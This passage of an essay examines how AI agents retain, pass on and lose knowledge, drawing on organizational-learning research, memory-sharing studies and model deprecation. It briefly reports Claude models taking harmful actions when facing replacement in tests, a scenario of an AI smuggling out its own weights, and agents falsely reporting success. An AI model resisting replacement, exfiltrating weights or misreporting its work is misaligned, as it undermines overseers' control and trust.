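Liu modeled the experiment on one with people, which had a different result. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player, who could edit it before passing it on. Part of each player's bonus depended on how well the next player did, so everyone had a reason to write a useful message.

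The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each generation completed about one and a half more than the last. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. A weak player did little lasting harm because they usually left most of the message intact. In some chains, one person won a game, the next failed its first level, and the one after that won again.

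Tessler and colleagues compared their chains with people from an earlier experiment. Those people could restart at the last level they had reached, while each new member of a chain started at the first level. The people also had unlimited lives, so they may have played more adventurously. The comparison is less closely matched than Liu's, in which the chain and the single agent faced the same situations in the same order.

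The tasks differ too much to show that people are better than AI agents at passing on what they know. Liu's agents met a new version of the world in every life, so they couldn't pass on a route, and many of the rules took more than one life to work out. The people also wrote longer messages. The typical message grew from two sentences to six over the eight generations, and one that Tessler and colleagues reproduce is well over 400 characters long, more than Liu's agents could use. Since longer notes recovered much of the loss in Liu's experiment, length might explain part of the difference.

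People also have trouble passing on abstract knowledge. In *Discovering and (occasionally) transmitting abstract knowledge in a crafting game*, Prystawski compared individuals who played 40 rounds with chains of four people who played ten rounds each. The items individuals made became significantly more valuable over the rounds, but the chains' items didn't. Some messages were much more helpful than others, which may be why the chains didn't improve steadily. The kind of knowledge could matter more than whether people or models pass it on. Having people play Liu's worlds would test this directly.

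### Knowledge that goes stale, and training that overwrites

A note can survive in perfect condition and become useless. Suppose the developers in the earlier example stop keeping the version number in three places and move it to a single file. The old rule was right when the agent saved it, but an agent that follows it now will waste time or put back something the developers removed. (Notes that were wrong from the start cause other problems, especially once several agents share them.)

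GitHub's agents can catch a stale rule like this one by checking it against the code. A note that a customer prefers phone calls, or that a supplier needs two weeks' notice, cites nothing an agent can look up. Even when evidence is available, agents don't always give it enough weight. Liu cites three studies from 2026 in which agents relied on stored content that current evidence contradicted.

An expiry date, such as GitHub's 28-day limit on unused entries, is a cruder solution. It removes many stale notes but could also remove a correct rule about a task that comes up once a year. An operator has to accept that agents will either lose some good notes or use some bad ones.

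Even perfect storage would not bring the retention rate to 1. An agent's notes on a discontinued product would lose much of their value, just as Lockheed's experience with the first version of its airliner did.

Operators could also try to put experience into a model's weights by training it further on records of its work. This risks what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task changes weights that older skills also depend on, and those skills can get worse if the training material doesn't exercise them. Developers reduce the damage by mixing in older material, but they have to know which skills to protect.

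The developer can keep the earlier weights and return to them, which no employer can do with a person. But going back means losing whatever the new training added, and the developer can't rely on merging the two sets of weights to get a model with the strengths of both.

### When a different model inherits the notes

Each of Liu's chains used one model throughout, so the finding that a new agent causes no loss applies to a fresh copy of the same model. It may not hold when an operator switches to a different model.

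Liu's experiment gives slight evidence that a note's usefulness depends on which model reads it. Several of the designer's notes stated every rule of a world, but the model Liu used for checking couldn't play well from them until they were reworded. So a complete note can fail with a particular model, and notes that a model wrote for its own copies might fail with a successor from another developer. The successor might also make better use of them than their author did. If the operator has kept the raw records, it is safer to have the new model write its own notes.

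Besides knowledge about the work, a successor needs to know which actions are unresolved and which permissions still apply. *HGC* (2026), a paper on switching between providers of AI agents, gives the example of a coding agent that ordered a software release and never received a reply, so the release may or may not have gone out. The replacement has to know that this is unresolved and check with the release system before it allows anything that conflicts. It also must not apply an old approval to a release that has since changed. Changing providers can also put old material off limits, because permission to show confidential documents to one provider doesn't extend to the next.

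### When every copy leaves on the same day

People mostly leave an organization a few at a time, so those who remain can teach the newcomers. But when a developer withdraws a model, every agent that runs on it through the developer's service stops working at the same time.

Customers usually get some warning before a model is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company first marks a model as "deprecated", meaning it still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Its listed dates gave customers 114 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 62 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 60 for Claude Haiku 3. Anthropic retired the first two on the same day, February 19, 2026. The automation company Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that after that date all requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would return an error,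 and any automated process using them would fail.

Two months is enough time to run the old and new models side by side, compare their work and rewrite notes the new model misreads. Three days before the retirement Make had announced, users of Anthropic's newest models did not get this chance.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every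 customer. Its other models remained available. The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different safeguards but share the same underlying model. An organization with access to both could have kept one as a backup for the other and still lost both at once. A backup model from another developer would have been safer, although agents running on it might have interpreted the notes differently.

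The practical damage was probably limited, because Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order and few customers can have built up much experience with them. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done more damage. Customers may also find it hard to judge which models are at risk. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models in October, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

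### What developers promise about retired models

A retired model need not be gone for good, since the developer can keep the file containing its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses, though it doesn't commit to acting on them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

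Anthropic gave several reasons for the promise. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can learn from old models. Retirement may also carry a safety risk, since some Claude models in fictional test scenarios took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

A company can preserve a model's weights without letting customers use them. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, so it can't offer all of them indefinitely. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still use that model and developers can request access, but the company doesn't promise the same for others. A customer whose notes made sense only to a retired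 model would usually have to manage without that model. Companies that run their own copy of an openly available model don't have this problem.

Sometimes a developer perhaps ought to destroy the weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström imagines that Anthropic has to quickly shut down a model with dangerous abilities, for instance in building biological weapons. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights could be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve them.

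## Moving knowledge between units, and what copying changes

A company with ten plants may have solved a problem in one of them and still have it in the other nine. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports that otherwise comparable units of a company often differ in performance by a factor of two, and sometimes by as much as ten. An operator of AI agents could try to close such gaps by copying the best agent. How well this works depends on what the copy includes, and on whether copies that have since learned different things can combine what they know.

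### Shipyards, chip makers and pizza stores

Economists who study transfer between units ask how much another unit's experience is worth compared with one's own. In its simplest form,

useful experience = own experience + θ × (everyone else's experience)

If θ (theta) is 0, units learn nothing from each other. If it is 1, a yard learns as much from a ship built in another yard as from one it built itself.

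Argote and colleagues found that knowledge transferred to new Liberty shipyards when they opened but not afterwards. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the first ones had, perhaps because they could adopt the layouts and methods earlier yards had developed. Once a yard was running, the other yards' continuing experience had no measurable effect on its productivity.

As with forgetting, better data led to a different conclusion. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, used a new data set on wartime shipbuilding and found that learning from others was a significant source of productivity growth and may have contributed more than a yard's own experience. Yet they found that θ between yards was small.

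Both findings can be true if there are many others to learn from. Suppose θ is 0.05 and a yard has 40 neighbors of its own size. Each neighbor's experience is worth a twentieth of the yard's own, but all 40 together are worth twice the yard's own. An operator can run thousands of AI agents, so even poor transfer between any two of them could add up to a lot, provided they aren't all learning the same thing.

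Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that θ was about a third in the semiconductor industry, meaning that memory-chip makers learned three times as much from a unit of their own production as from a unit of another firm's. Know-how spread between countries as easily as within them. It spread poorly from one generation of chips to the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of seven generations.

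Ownership can matter more than distance when knowledge moves between units. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores belonged to ten franchisees of the same corporation. Their unit costs fell significantly as they gained experience, but that experience lost its value rapidly. Stores benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners.

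Incentives seem to be only part of the explanation for this. An owner gains from passing a trick on to another of their own stores and gains nothing from helping a competitor. But Szulanski studied 122 attempts to transfer a best practice within eight companies, where the two sides had the same employer, and found that lack of motivation was not the main obstacle. The recipients often didn't know enough to use the practice (a lack of absorptive capacity). Often nobody could say exactly why the practice worked (causal ambiguity), or the two units had a difficult relationship. Stores with a common owner may have had more contact, and so more chances to get past these problems.

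### What nobody thinks to write down

Contact matters because people can't always say what they know. Researchers use the term tacit knowledge for what people can't put into words or never think to. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, argued that all knowledge is partly tacit, even algebra. A pupil can memorize the rules for solving equations, but also has to know more unstated rules than anyone could list, such as that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, and on a Tuesday as on a Monday.

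Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, about two years after first getting one to work. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to judge, because the laser either worked or didn't.

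In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalls that the journals had very good information about how to build one type of laser, yet everyone who relied on articles alone failed. The problem was the length of the wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode, which a circuit diagram doesn't show. Builders naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

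People trying to build a laser needed contact with someone who had built a working one, and advice from anyone else was not enough. Much later, Western laboratories failed to reproduce a Moscow group's measurements on sapphire crystals until researchers from Glasgow visited Moscow and one of the Russians visited Glasgow. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe.

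In Liu's experiment, the writers of the short notes left out observations because they didn't know which ones would matter. The laser builders' articles failed for much the same reason. But a visitor could copy the metal frame without understanding why it was there. Copying an AI agent copies everything it has learned, again without anyone needing to understand it.

### Patel's automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, starts from this difference in the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He argues that a company whose workers and managers were all AIs would grow and improve at unprecedented speed.

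Patel first assumes that copying preserves skill. A company with one AI engineer as good as its best human engineer could have a million, with their "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", and could also duplicate a whole team that works well together. Patel then assumes that the copies all pursue the firm's goal, so managers don't have to worry about employees' own aims. Copying a worker doesn't by itself guarantee that they will. Finally, Patel assumes that whatever the copies learn in their separate jobs can be merged without loss. A central AI would take in every customer conversation and engineering decision, with every bit of tacit knowledge "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration". In the economists' terms, θ would be 1 between every pair of workers.

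If all this holds, a successful firm can copy itself, including its culture, which no human firm can do. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay is about future systems that can do almost any job a person can, so experiments on today's agents can't refute it, but they can show which of its premises already hold and what prevents the others from holding.

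### Copying an experienced worker

An operator who loads a model's weights on another machine doesn't have to explain anything to the new copy. If training has made the model good at telling a serious test failure from a trivial one, every copy will be equally good at it, even if no engineer could write down how the model does it.

Copying avoids all three obstacles that Szulanski found. The recipient can absorb the knowledge because it is the same model. Causal ambiguity does no harm because the operator copies everything, whether or not it matters. And there is no relationship between source and recipient that could hinder the transfer.

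If the operator also copies the agent's context and memory store, the copy is a duplicate of an experienced worker. If the operator copies every member of a team this way, even the team's record of who is good at what stays accurate. So Patel's first premise is largely right, and it holds even for the knowledge that human organizations find hardest to move.

Copying has two limits. First, it multiplies a skill that already exists, so someone must already have trained an excellent engineer, which the essay takes for granted. Second, a copy knows the original's workplace, not necessarily its new one. Szulanski points out that causal ambiguity can also come from poorly understood features of the new setting. If an agent with two years of notes on one customer's software is copied and sent to another customer, the copy arrives with all the original's general skill and a lot of detail that no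 longer applies.

### Averaging what the copies learn

Copying moves knowledge in one direction, from an original to a duplicate. Merging combines what many copies have learned separately, and the best-known method works directly on their weights.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, contrasts how digital agents share knowledge with how brains do. When analog hardware such as a brain dies, its knowledge is lost unless a younger one has learned to imitate its outputs, a process Hinton calls "slow and painful". Thousands of identical digital agents can each learn from different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

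The method has four steps. Every copy starts with the same weights, w. Each one works through its own data and calculates a small change to the weights, Δ, that would reduce its errors. The copies send these changes to each other, or to a central computer, which averages them. Then every copy applies the average:

new weights = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

and the cycle begins again. As long as each copy takes a single small step and has the same amount of data, nothing is lost. The slope of an average error is the average of the slopes, so the copies end up exactly where one model would be if it had taken that step on all the data. Developers routinely train large models in this way, with the copies spread over many chips.

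It also moves far more information than a note can. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton puts the exchange at about a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections. One of Liu's 300-character notes holds at most about 2,400 bits. Most of the trillion bits will contain nothing new, but no one has to guess which ones matter, as the writer of a note does.

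The guarantee disappears when copies learn on their own for a long time before they merge, because each then calculates its changes from weights that the others no longer have. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights in turn and need to multiply it by 4 overall. One copy learns weights of 1 and 4, and another learns 4 and 1. Both are right, but averaging them gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply the input by 6.25. Copies that start from the same weights and stay close to them usually have less trouble, but the risk grows as they move apart. Researchers call this problem interference, and it also occurs when two copies change the same weight in opposite directions, because the changes cancel.

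Averaging also dilutes rare lessons, even when it is exact. If one copy in a thousand changes its weights after learning something about an unusual contract, and the other 999 leave those weights unchanged, the merged model gets a thousandth of the change. This accurately reflects how rare the contract is, but it is a poor way to ensure that the next agent to see one knows what to do.

Patel expects future firms to do better than this by using summaries, passing internal representations directly between models, or editing particular weights to record an insight. But repeated summarizing caused most of the loss for the strongest models in Liu's experiment, and editing many facts into a model's weights currently makes it forget others. Passing internal representations directly could avoid having to put experience into words, but Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may still want their AIs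 to communicate in discrete symbols, because this constraint forces the AIs to compress what they know into an insight.

Most agents at work today don't merge weights at all, and share what they learn as text or code.

### Sharing lessons in writing

For a lesson to spread this way, one agent has to write it down, the system has to accept it into the shared store and retrieve it for the right task, and another agent has to understand it. Knowledge can be lost at any of these steps, but the method has a clear advantage over averaging because the agents don't need to have the same weights.

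*CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more capable model in a data center to help small, weak models that run on servers close to users. The capable model reviews the records of their work, extracts advice and sends it to any agent that faces a similar subgoal, without retraining any model. With this help, the weak agents sometimes succeeded at tasks where a standard agent with its own memory always failed. They improved further when stronger models of other kinds joined and contributed their experience.

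An entry in a store is still only advice. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lesson works better when software enforces it. Agents on a software team notice a recurring problem and propose a rule, which must pass an approval process to be adopted. Each rule specifies when it applies, who is responsible, what evidence they must supply and what happens if they don't. The system then builds the adopted rule into the software that assigns and checks work.

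In one run, agents kept breaking each other's code by changing shared interfaces. At step 12 of 336, an agent proposed that nobody should approve such a change without comparing it with the written specification and running current tests. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it twice. By the end, the system had enforced it 211 times on 12 sets of proposed changes, 11 of which eventually went into the product.

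Du and colleagues tested whether such rules outlast the agents that made them by having new teams work on new products with and without the rules. The new teams received no code, notes or history from the old team. They had no inherited rules in 30 runs, the old team's rules as text in another 30, and the same text plus software that enforced it in 30 more. All runs used GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows the share of test cases that the finished software passed.

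| What the new team inherited | Test cases passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% | 13.2% to 41.1% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% | 24.1% to 46.4% |
| The same rules, enforced by software | 41.2% | 23.4% to 54.5% |

Enforced rules beat no rules by 15.8 percentage points, and more than half of that gain came from the text of the rules alone. Enforcement added 6.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 15.6, so its benefit could be substantial or close to nothing. A separate comparison makes the benefit more believable: teams on Claude Opus 4.6 that developed their own rules from the start fully met 22.2% of the requirements with enforcement and 15.0% without it.

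The design may have put text at a disadvantage. A fixed formula, not the language model, chooses what each agent does next. Enforced rules change the numbers that go into the formula, while written rules affect only the language model's work, such as editing code. Text might do better in a team whose model makes all the decisions.

Even so, the result fits what happened at the manufacturing plants where a new second shift caught up quickly. A rule that software enforces, like the know-how built into those plants' machines, applies to newcomers' work without their having to read, believe or remember it.

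The inherited rules were also easy to pass on. In the runs where Du and colleagues counted them, 87% of the rules that came into lasting use concerned reviewing and merging work, preparing releases, or keeping evidence up to date. Nearly any software team can use rules like these. A package of nine similar rules also raised the average score of a coding agent working alone from 64.2% to 70.9% on 25 tasks. Knowledge about a particular product would probably not have transferred as well.

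### When another agent's experience helps

How much an agent gains from others depends heavily on what it already knows. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system for organizations in which each user has their own agent. The agents pool general procedures and keep each user's preferences private. A shared entry might include the steps for booking a hotel, one of which is to check the user's budget, but the agent gets the budget itself from that user's own store.

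One of their tests used recorded pages from real websites, and an agent had to choose the right element and action at each step. With the model Qwen 3.6-27B, agents got 36.9% of steps right with no memory, 43.1% with their own memory and 47.2% when they could also use other agents' experience. But Hu and colleagues had set up this test so that no agent had experience of the website it would face. They then reassigned the same practice tasks among the users, so that agents had more and more relevant experience of their own.

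| Share of tasks on a website the agent already knew | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

Other agents' experience helped only where an agent had gaps in its own. The simple formula with θ leaves this out, because it adds up everyone's experience as though no two units ever learned the same thing. Even with perfect transfer, a thousand copies that handle the same kinds of request will soon have little left to teach each other.

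Results from household tasks in *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. Four agents collected experience in different parts of a simulated home, which they explored through text. Details such as where the kettle stands stay in an agent's own memory, while general procedures, such as filling a kettle before heating it, can go into a shared one. In homes with an unfamiliar layout, agents completed 89.6% of tasks with only their own memory, 97.1% with only the shared memory and 97.9% with both. These figures come from a single set of stored memories, so the 0.8-point gain from adding agents' own memory to the shared one may mean little. The 7.5-point difference between own and shared memory is large, and it appeared in homes where the agents' own experience fitted least.

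Liao and colleagues also designed MemCo to share a procedure only if a cautious estimate of its success rate, the lower end of a statistical confidence interval, is at least 0.35. They don't use the raw success rate because a procedure that worked in its only attempt would have a perfect score on little evidence. One success in one attempt gives an estimate of 0.27, which is too low, and two in two give 0.43. Using this estimate instead of the raw success rate cut the shared memory from 736 entries to 426. The agents then completed about two percentage points more tasks in familiar layouts and one and a half more in unfamiliar ones.

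Hu and colleagues also found that a smaller store can work better. They compared an edited pool, in which the system merges, replaces and deletes entries, with one that only grows. The tasks tested whether a coding agent would follow instructions a user had given over many earlier sessions. Each row of the table covers a different group of 20 users.

| Entries in the edited pool | Score | Entries in the growing pool | Score |
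|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69.3 | 462 | 62.7 |
| 17 | 66.9 | 467 | 65.7 |
| 1 | 71.7 | 493 | 68.6 |

In the last row, agents with a shared pool of one entry did better than agents with a pool of 493. A single entry can't have taught them much, so most of that score must have come from their own memories. The larger pool may have done harm by crowding out those memories, since an agent saw only five entries at a time from the two stores combined. Size wasn't the only difference between the pools, though, because the larger pool's entries came from a process that couldn't see what was already there.

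Liao and colleagues tested crowding more directly. They replaced MemCo's selection of entries with a fixed rule that gave each agent five entries from its own memory and five from the shared one. The agents received more text but scored 10.7 points lower in familiar layouts and 16.1 points lower in unfamiliar ones. Their score in unfamiliar layouts was about 82%, below the 89.6% they reached with no shared memory.

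These results count against Patel's third premise as a description of current agents. A store can preserve every entry exactly and make it available to every agent, but the "due consideration" fails. The agent has to find the few entries relevant to its task, and the others can mislead it. Stronger models than Qwen3-32B, which Liao and colleagues used here, may be better at ignoring irrelevant entries. They would still have to tell which of a million colleagues' lessons apply to the case at hand, and lessons often don't include the conditions under which they hold.

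The quality of shared experience also matters. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, which were less reliable, agents that shared experience lost 5.9 points, while those relying on their own memories lost 1.5. The comparison is uneven because the shared entries were usually about the same website the agent was using, so they affected its behavior more, whether they helped or hurt.

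Preferences were the hardest thing to share safely. In one version of the system, agents could also see other users' preferences, with labels showing whose they were and instructions not to apply them. This version did worse on average than ShareMem with all four models on both tests that involved preferences. Hu and colleagues examined the failures and found agents that had followed another user's preferences anyway. Seven of the ten places in each search were reserved for entries from the agent's own user. Without this rule, fewer than two of the ten came from that user.

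## When turnover and forgetting help an organization learn

Forgetting hurt Lockheed and the ambulance companies. But retaining knowledge can also hurt an organization if its members agree on a wrong answer and nobody is left who would try another. In the best-known model of this problem, replacing some experienced members with ignorant newcomers can increase how much the organization knows.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploration (searching and experimenting) from exploitation (refining and using the methods an organization already has). The two compete for the same time and money. Organizations tend to favor exploitation because its returns are quicker and more certain, and because each improvement in a familiar method makes unfamiliar ones look worse by comparison. An organization that learns from its results may therefore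 stop experimenting.

### March's model

The model's world consists of 30 yes-or-no questions, each with a right answer. An organization has 50 members, who start with random beliefs: on each question a member is equally likely to believe yes, believe no or have no opinion. The organization also has a code, meaning the official beliefs in its procedures and norms, which starts with no opinions at all. Nobody ever observes the right answers. Beliefs change in only two ways in each period:

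- Where the code has an opinion and a member believes something else, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p₁.
- The organization updates its code from the members who have more right answers than the code. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number of them who disagree with it minus the number who agree.

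A small case with five questions and three members shows how these two processes can work against each other.

| Question | Code | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Only Ana has more right answers than the code, so the organization can learn only from her. She disagrees with the code on question 4, so k is 1. If p₂ is 0.5, the code adopts her answer with probability 0.5. But in the same period Ana may replace her right answer with the code's wrong one. If p₁ is 0.9, the chance that the code stays wrong and Ana conforms is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If that happens, nobody has the right answer to question 4, and these three people can never recover it.

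If p₁ is 0.1, the chance of losing the answer in that period is only 5%. If the code doesn't change, Ana will usually still disagree with it in the next period, so the organization gets another chance to learn from her. Her answer eventually reaches the code 91% of the time if she learns slowly and 53% if she learns fast.

Fast learning helps Ben and Cleo, who can each correct one mistake by copying the code. So it raises the average member's knowledge at first, but it also removes the disagreement the organization needs to improve. In March's simulations, members and code always ended up with identical beliefs, some of them wrong. They knew the most at the end when members learned slowly from the code and the code changed quickly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. The fast learners got most of the benefit, although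 the slow ones contributed most of the new knowledge.

### What newcomers add

March then let each member leave with probability p₃ in each period and filled each vacancy with a newcomer who had random beliefs. Newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. Turnover lowered the knowledge in the code when members learned slowly (p₁ = 0.1), but a moderate amount raised it when they learned fast (p₁ = 0.9).

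The five questions show how an ignorant newcomer can help. Suppose the code has adopted Ana's answer and is now wrong only on question 5. A newcomer arrives who is right on questions 3 and 5 and has wrong answers or none on the others. The newcomer has two right answers and the code has four, so the code can't learn from the newcomer yet. But if p₁ is 0.9, there is a 7% chance that after one period the newcomer has picked up the code's answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 and still has their own answer to question 5. The newcomer then knows more than the code, which can learn the fifth answer from them. A useful newcomer has learned most of what the organization knows but not yet all of its mistakes. Any one newcomer is unlikely to reach that point, but an organization with 50 members and 10% turnover gets about five newcomers every period.

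Turnover matters more when the world changes. March let each right answer flip with a probability of 2% per period. Without turnover, beliefs stop changing once everyone agrees with the code, so they grow steadily more out of date. A code that had every answer right and then froze would have about 75% of them right after 17 periods and 56% after 50, approaching the 50% expected by chance. March found that without turnover the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, while with turnover of 10% it stayed moderately high.

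This is consistent with the evidence that departing paramedics hurt ambulance companies, because higher turnover also lowered the average member's knowledge in March's model. The benefit goes to the code and the long-serving members who can learn from it, so a company that writes little down has less to gain.

The model shows that turnover can help, but not how often it does. It assumes that recruiting is free and that the organization can tell which members know more than it does without observing the right answers. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds several features of real organizations to the simulation and still finds that low turnover helps when members learn quickly from the code. It also finds a large benefit from letting members experiment in moderation. March's result therefore probably doesn't depend on one particular set of rules, although both papers report simulations.

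### Competency traps and deliberate unlearning

An organization can also get stuck with an inferior method without any pressure to conform. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a competency trap, in which an organization keeps practicing an inferior method because it gets good results, and never gets enough experience with a better method for that one to be worth using.

Suppose a firm completes 80% of its jobs on time with a method it has used for years. A new method would reach 95% with as much practice but manages only 60% in its first month. A manager who compares the two after that month will go back to the old method, and further practice with it will widen the gap. The manager has read the results correctly, but the results depend on the firm's skill at each method as well as on how good the method is.

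Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine as examples. They argue that an organization is more likely to escape the trap when the new method is far better or people learn it quickly. An organization is more likely to stay in the trap if it chooses between methods quickly, based on early results.

Escaping such a trap may require forgetting on purpose. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental from purposeful forgetting, and points out that a company trying to change must often discard knowledge that ties it to the past, including bad habits learned from a partner. Steinway's missing blueprints were a harmful accidental loss. A firm that retires its old ordering system so that staff have to learn the new one is forgetting on purpose.

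Turnover is a crude way for an organization to unlearn, because a departing veteran takes good habits along with bad ones. An operator of AI agents can remove a single note and leave the rest, which no employer can do with a person's memory. But somebody has to realize that the note is holding the agents back, which is hard in a competency trap because the note appears to work.

The benefits of stored methods are also much easier to measure than the benefits missed by not looking for better ones. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 stored skills that agents use at Yahoo. In a survey of 67 engineers there, respondents reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. A survey like this can't measure the value of a better procedure that nobody has tried.

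### Agents that stick with what worked

Experience sometimes makes AI agents perform worse. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, changed agents' tools without telling them. Agents with experience of the old tools then failed most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated the call that had worked before, even when the tool's current definition showed the change, and then reported success. Announcing the update barely helped. The failure occurred with every kind of memory in the study and got worse with more experience.

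This resembles March's changing world more than a competency trap, because the old method had stopped working altogether. It is strong evidence that keeping an agent without memories can be useful. But it doesn't justify wiping every memory, since Xu and colleagues also found that experience made agents succeed when a tool's documentation was incomplete.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026), by contrast, found a benefit from persistent memory. Its agents had to discover which tool did what, and in one condition this changed over time. Persistent memory raised their completion rate in that condition by 14 percentage points. The results probably differ because an agent with no memory had to rediscover the tools by trial and error, whereas Xu and colleagues' newcomers could often read what they needed. If so, fresh agents do best where the current state of the world is easy to look up.

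Agents also seem slow to notice change and reluctant to try alternatives. In 36.3% of eligible episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave the same assessment of their environment before and after it changed. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) finds that people vary their strategies more from one episode to the next, while agents more often reuse a strategy that has worked.

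A written memory can make this worse when an agent records a few results as a rule. *CaliMem* (2026) describes an agent that was looking for the best settings for a data analysis. After two alternatives to using 2,000 genes lowered its score, it recorded that 2,000 was already the best. Since the agent reads such claims before every later decision, two unlucky trials can keep it from returning to a whole range of options.

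### Copies with a common memory

A team of copies that all read one memory store looks like an extreme case of March's model, with the store as the organizational code. The team has three of the conditions that hurt March's organizations.

Among 50 people with random beliefs, somebody almost certainly has the right answer to any given question. Fifty copies of a model with the same weights and context start out far better informed than March's recruits, but they will tend to give the same answer. If that answer is wrong, there may be no copy with the right one for the others to learn from.

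Agents also learn from the code almost at once. If every agent loads the shared store at the start of each task, p₁ is close to 1 for whatever it loads. Imperfect retrieval slows this learning because an agent usually sees only a few of the entries.

And no real newcomers arrive. Starting another copy adds a worker but no beliefs that the earlier copies didn't start with.

Rules for admitting lessons can favor methods that agents already use often. MemCo's rule against sharing a procedure after a single success improved results, but it also means that a promising new method can qualify only if some agents keep trying it.

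Two other differences from March's model favor the agents. The members of March's organization never observe the right answers, but a coding agent can run a test and find out that the code is wrong. An agent's learning from a store is also reversible. A person can't set aside a company's way of thinking at will after absorbing it, but an operator can run a copy of the agent without the store, and that copy will work as though it had never read it. The operator can run this copy alongside agents that still use the store, whereas a company has to lose a veteran to make room for a newcomer.

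### Other sources of variety

Turnover helps in March's model only by adding variety, so an operator could get the same benefit in other ways. The main options differ in what they add.

| Source | What it supplies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Different starting beliefs and skills, as with March's recruits | Any mistakes the models have in common |
| Separate memories | Different experience, and time to test a lesson before others adopt it | The weights, and so much of how agents interpret experience |
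| Random variation | Different actions in the same situation | Beliefs, unless someone records what worked |
| Fresh agents | Freedom from wrong or outdated lessons | Whatever is wrong in the weights |

Keeping agents' memories separate has the same effect as slow learning, because a lesson that one agent picks up can't displace what the others believe. March saw no easy way to get people to learn slowly, since those who do so help the organization but put themselves at a disadvantage. Employees likewise have reason to want turnover among their colleagues but secure jobs for themselves. An operator of AI agents doesn't have to solve either problem, because it can control which agents read the shared memory store. It can, for example, give nine agents in ten access and withhold it from the tenth. The tenth will repeat some mistakes that the others have learned to avoid, but this lets the operator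 check whether they are still mistakes.

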